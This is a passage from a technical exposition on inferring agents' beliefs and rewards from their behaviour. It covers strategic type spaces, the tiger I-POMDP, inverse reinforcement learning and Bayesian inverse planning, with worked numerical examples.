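In the first round, a type that thinks the bad state is more likely than the good one loses action *a*. Any other type keeps both actions, because it might expect the other player to choose *a* in the good state. In later rounds, a type loses *a* if it gives a probability above one half to the event that the state is bad or the other player has only *b* left. No type ever loses *b*. So all that matters about a type is the round in which it loses *a*, if it ever does. Types that give the bad state probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 have different hierarchies, but both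 lose *a* in round one, so they count as the same in this game.

A machine with two states can generate all these descriptions. It starts in the state "both actions left" and at each round either stays there or moves to "only *b* left", where it remains. Gossner and Veiel prove that every finite game has such a *finite automaton* for each player. Each description it generates is the sequence of action sets that survive round after round. They call the set of these descriptions the *strategic type space* and prove that it is the unique smallest set that still allows one to compute the iterated best replies. One can reduce any larger such set to it in exactly one way.

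If the players have different dominant actions in the bad state, the automaton needs two states for "both actions left", one for odd rounds and one for even rounds. Suppose that *b* is dominant for player 1 in the bad state and *a* for player 2. In round one, some types of player 1 are left with only *b*, and some types of player 2 with only *a*. In round two, a type of player 1 that expects the good state, and expects player 2 to be left with only *a*, wants to match, so it is left with only *a*. Player 1 can therefore first be left with only *b* in odd rounds and with only *a* in even rounds, and the reverse holds for player 2.

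The proof that finitely many states are enough uses two facts. First, the set of surviving actions can only shrink, so for a player with five actions it changes at most four times. Only the stretches between changes can grow without limit. Second, each step from one round to the next applies the same rule to a finite collection of possibilities, namely which action sets can occur together, so the results must eventually repeat. Beyond some point, a longer stretch therefore has the same effect on what can follow as some shorter one, so there are only finitely many kinds of stretch. The sets visited so far and the kinds of stretch between them determine every possible continuation, and there are finitely many combinations of these.

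The proof does not give a practical way to build the automaton from a payoff table. It also depends on ICR, and Gossner and Veiel leave open whether finite descriptions are enough for related concepts that restrict how a player may correlate the others' actions with the facts.

The word "frame" also has a different meaning in this literature. Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues (2017) use it for a division of belief hierarchies into finitely many groups, where a type's group depends only on its beliefs about the facts and the others' groups. For example, one could divide the hierarchies in the first of the two games above by whether they give the bad state a probability above one half. The frame of an I-POMDP type, by contrast, is everything in the type except the belief.

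### Working backwards from behaviour

An observer who sees an agent open the right-hand door with one decision left learns that its expected reward for doing so was at least −1. If the prize is 10, listening costs 1 and the penalty is $L$, with $L$ at least 12, this means

$$p \ge \frac{L-1}{L+10}.$$

The agent with belief 0.95 and penalty 100 satisfies this condition, and so does the agent with belief 0.7 and penalty 20. They may act differently after further observations. If a growl comes from the right before the last decision, the first agent's belief falls to 0.77 and it listens. The second agent's belief falls to 0.29, and it opens the left-hand door.

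Other pairs of types agree after every growl. Expected rewards contain beliefs and payoffs only as products, so one can lower the probability of a state and raise its payoffs to compensate, as Kojevnikov and Song do when they replace players' real beliefs with a fictitious prior. Take a version of the game that ends when the agent opens a door. The usual agent, with a belief of 0.95, behaves exactly like one that has a belief of 0.5 and these payoffs:

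| | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right-hand door | 19 | −10 |
| Open the left-hand door | −190 | 1 |
| Listen | −1.9 | −0.1 |

At the start, both agents expect 4.5 from opening the right-hand door, −94.5 from opening the left-hand door and −1 from listening. After each growl, the second agent's three values remain proportional to the usual agent's, so the agents rank their plans the same way however long they listen. To rule out the second agent, the observer must either assume something about payoffs, for instance that listening has the same payoff wherever the tiger is, or change the situation. If someone moves the tiger at random and tells both agents, the usual agent listens and the second agent opens the right-hand door.

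*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, without further restrictions, nobody can recover an agent's discount factor, rewards and beliefs from its policy, even if they know the policy exactly. Work on this problem usually assumes that agents choose with some noise. *Showing versus Doing*, for instance, makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{Q/\lambda}$, where $Q$ is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and $\lambda$ measures the noise. The relative frequency of two actions then gives the difference in their values. With $\lambda = 1$, an agent that listens 73% of the time and opens a door 27% of the time values listening more by about 1. But the scale of the rewards remains unknown, because doubling both the rewards and $\lambda$ gives the same behaviour. The difference in values also depends on both beliefs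 and rewards, so it does not separate them.

### Assumptions that make inference possible

One solution is to know the rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study that inferred how professional tennis players thought the direction of their serve affected their chance of winning the game, which was possible because one can reasonably assume that players want to win. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a similar method in which the observer intervenes. An agent picks one of two treatments, a hidden variable decides which one works, and the observer sets that variable to 1 with probability $\alpha$. Suppose the agent thinks that one treatment cures 80% of patients when the variable is 1, the other cures 40% when it is 0, and neither works otherwise. The agent switches treatments at $\alpha = 1/3$, where $0.8\alpha = 0.4(1-\alpha)$. An observer who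 sees the switch there can conclude that the agent considers the first treatment twice as effective.

If the observer knows the agent's beliefs instead, the agent's choices limit what its rewards can be. Suppose an agent with one decision left listens at a belief of 0.85 and opens the right-hand door at 0.95. With a prize of 10 and a listening cost of 1, its penalty must be between about 63 and 210. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) reviews similar methods, which test whether the agent's action is optimal at each of a finite number of observed beliefs. It also covers the harder case where the observer does not know how accurate the agent's observations are.

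Mistakes about an agent's beliefs lead to mistakes about its rewards. Suppose an agent with a starting belief of 0.5 opens the right-hand door after hearing one growl from the left. An observer who thinks the agent's hearing is 85% accurate infers a belief of 0.85 and a penalty of at most 63. If the hearing is really 65% accurate, the belief is 0.65 and the penalty is at most about 21. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives an upper bound on this kind of error. The bound applies to a method that reconstructs an agent's beliefs with a learned model, then estimates rewards from people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours.

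Watching the agent in more than one setting also helps. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, two environments whose transitions differ enough identify the rewards up to a constant. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides the agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on what the agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it.

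*Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) separates the two parts of a type by assuming a particular formula. In its game, a proposer offers to exchange coloured chips with a responder, who may also have another offer. People often propose more generous exchanges than they need to. This could be because they like being generous, or because they wrongly think the responder will refuse anything less. In the simplest version of the model, an offer of size $x$ is worth $wx$ to the proposer if the responder accepts it. The proposer believes that the probability of acceptance rises with $x$ along an S-shaped curve, and the proposer's expected utility is $wx$ times that probability.

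For very large offers, acceptance is practically certain, so expected utility becomes a straight line with slope $w$. That slope gives the preference, and the values at smaller offers then give the beliefs, so no two sets of parameters produce the same behaviour over all possible offers. But this result depends on the assumed formula being right, and real data never cover all possible offers. When Ficici and Pfeffer fitted the model to people's play, they found that proposers had slightly incorrect beliefs about the other players.

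*Bayesian inverse planning* uses prior probabilities to choose among explanations that fit equally well. The observer gives a prior probability to each combination of a goal and an initial belief, and multiplies it by the probability of the agent's actions under that combination. If the types with beliefs 0.95 and 0.7 have prior probabilities of 80% and 20%, the observer still assigns them 80% and 20% after seeing the agent open the right-hand door, because both types were certain to open it.

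Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, apply the method to videos of a person looking for things in an apartment. They assume that the person at first considers every location possible and rules out each place after looking there, and they use language models to estimate how likely each action is. Their method answered 81.3% of questions about the person's goals and beliefs correctly, while people answered 93.0% correctly. These questions are easier than the general problem because the videos show what the person has already seen.

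Such methods are hard to test on people, partly because nobody knows people's true beliefs and goals. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) therefore studies language-model agents whose motivations and belief systems the researchers chose in advance. Many actions fit several of these profiles. For example, an agent that helps another may be altruistic, expecting a favour in return, or building a coalition.

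An observer who only needs to predict an agent's actions can infer its policy directly, without inferring its beliefs or rewards. *Nonparametric Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Policies in Interactive POMDPs* (Panella and Gmytrasiewicz, 2015) does this for the two-agent tiger game. Agent $i$ sees only noisy evidence of what $j$ does, and models $j$ as a finite-state controller. $i$'s prior allows any number of internal states but favours small controllers. Agent $i$ does not need to distinguish equivalent types of $j$, because they have the same controller.

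Panella and Gmytrasiewicz set $j$'s hearing accuracy to 0.96, 0.85 and 0.7, for which $j$'s optimal controllers have 3, 5 and 7 internal states, respectively. Agent $i$ received more reward the longer it had watched $j$, and it needed to watch longer when $j$'s controller was larger. The experiments kept learning separate from planning, so $j$ did not adapt to $i$ while $i$ was learning.

This approach also needs assumptions, because many policies fit any finite set of observations and the choice among them still depends on the prior. Jha and colleagues infer programmes, favouring short ones and assuming that the agent follows fixed rules apart from occasional random deviations. An inferred policy, like any controller, also contains no payoffs, so it cannot separate types that would react differently to new payoffs. Before the last growl, the agents with beliefs of 0.95 and 0.7 would both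 open the right-hand door. If the prize fell from 10 to 5, the first would expect −0.25 and still open it, while the second would expect −2.5 and listen.
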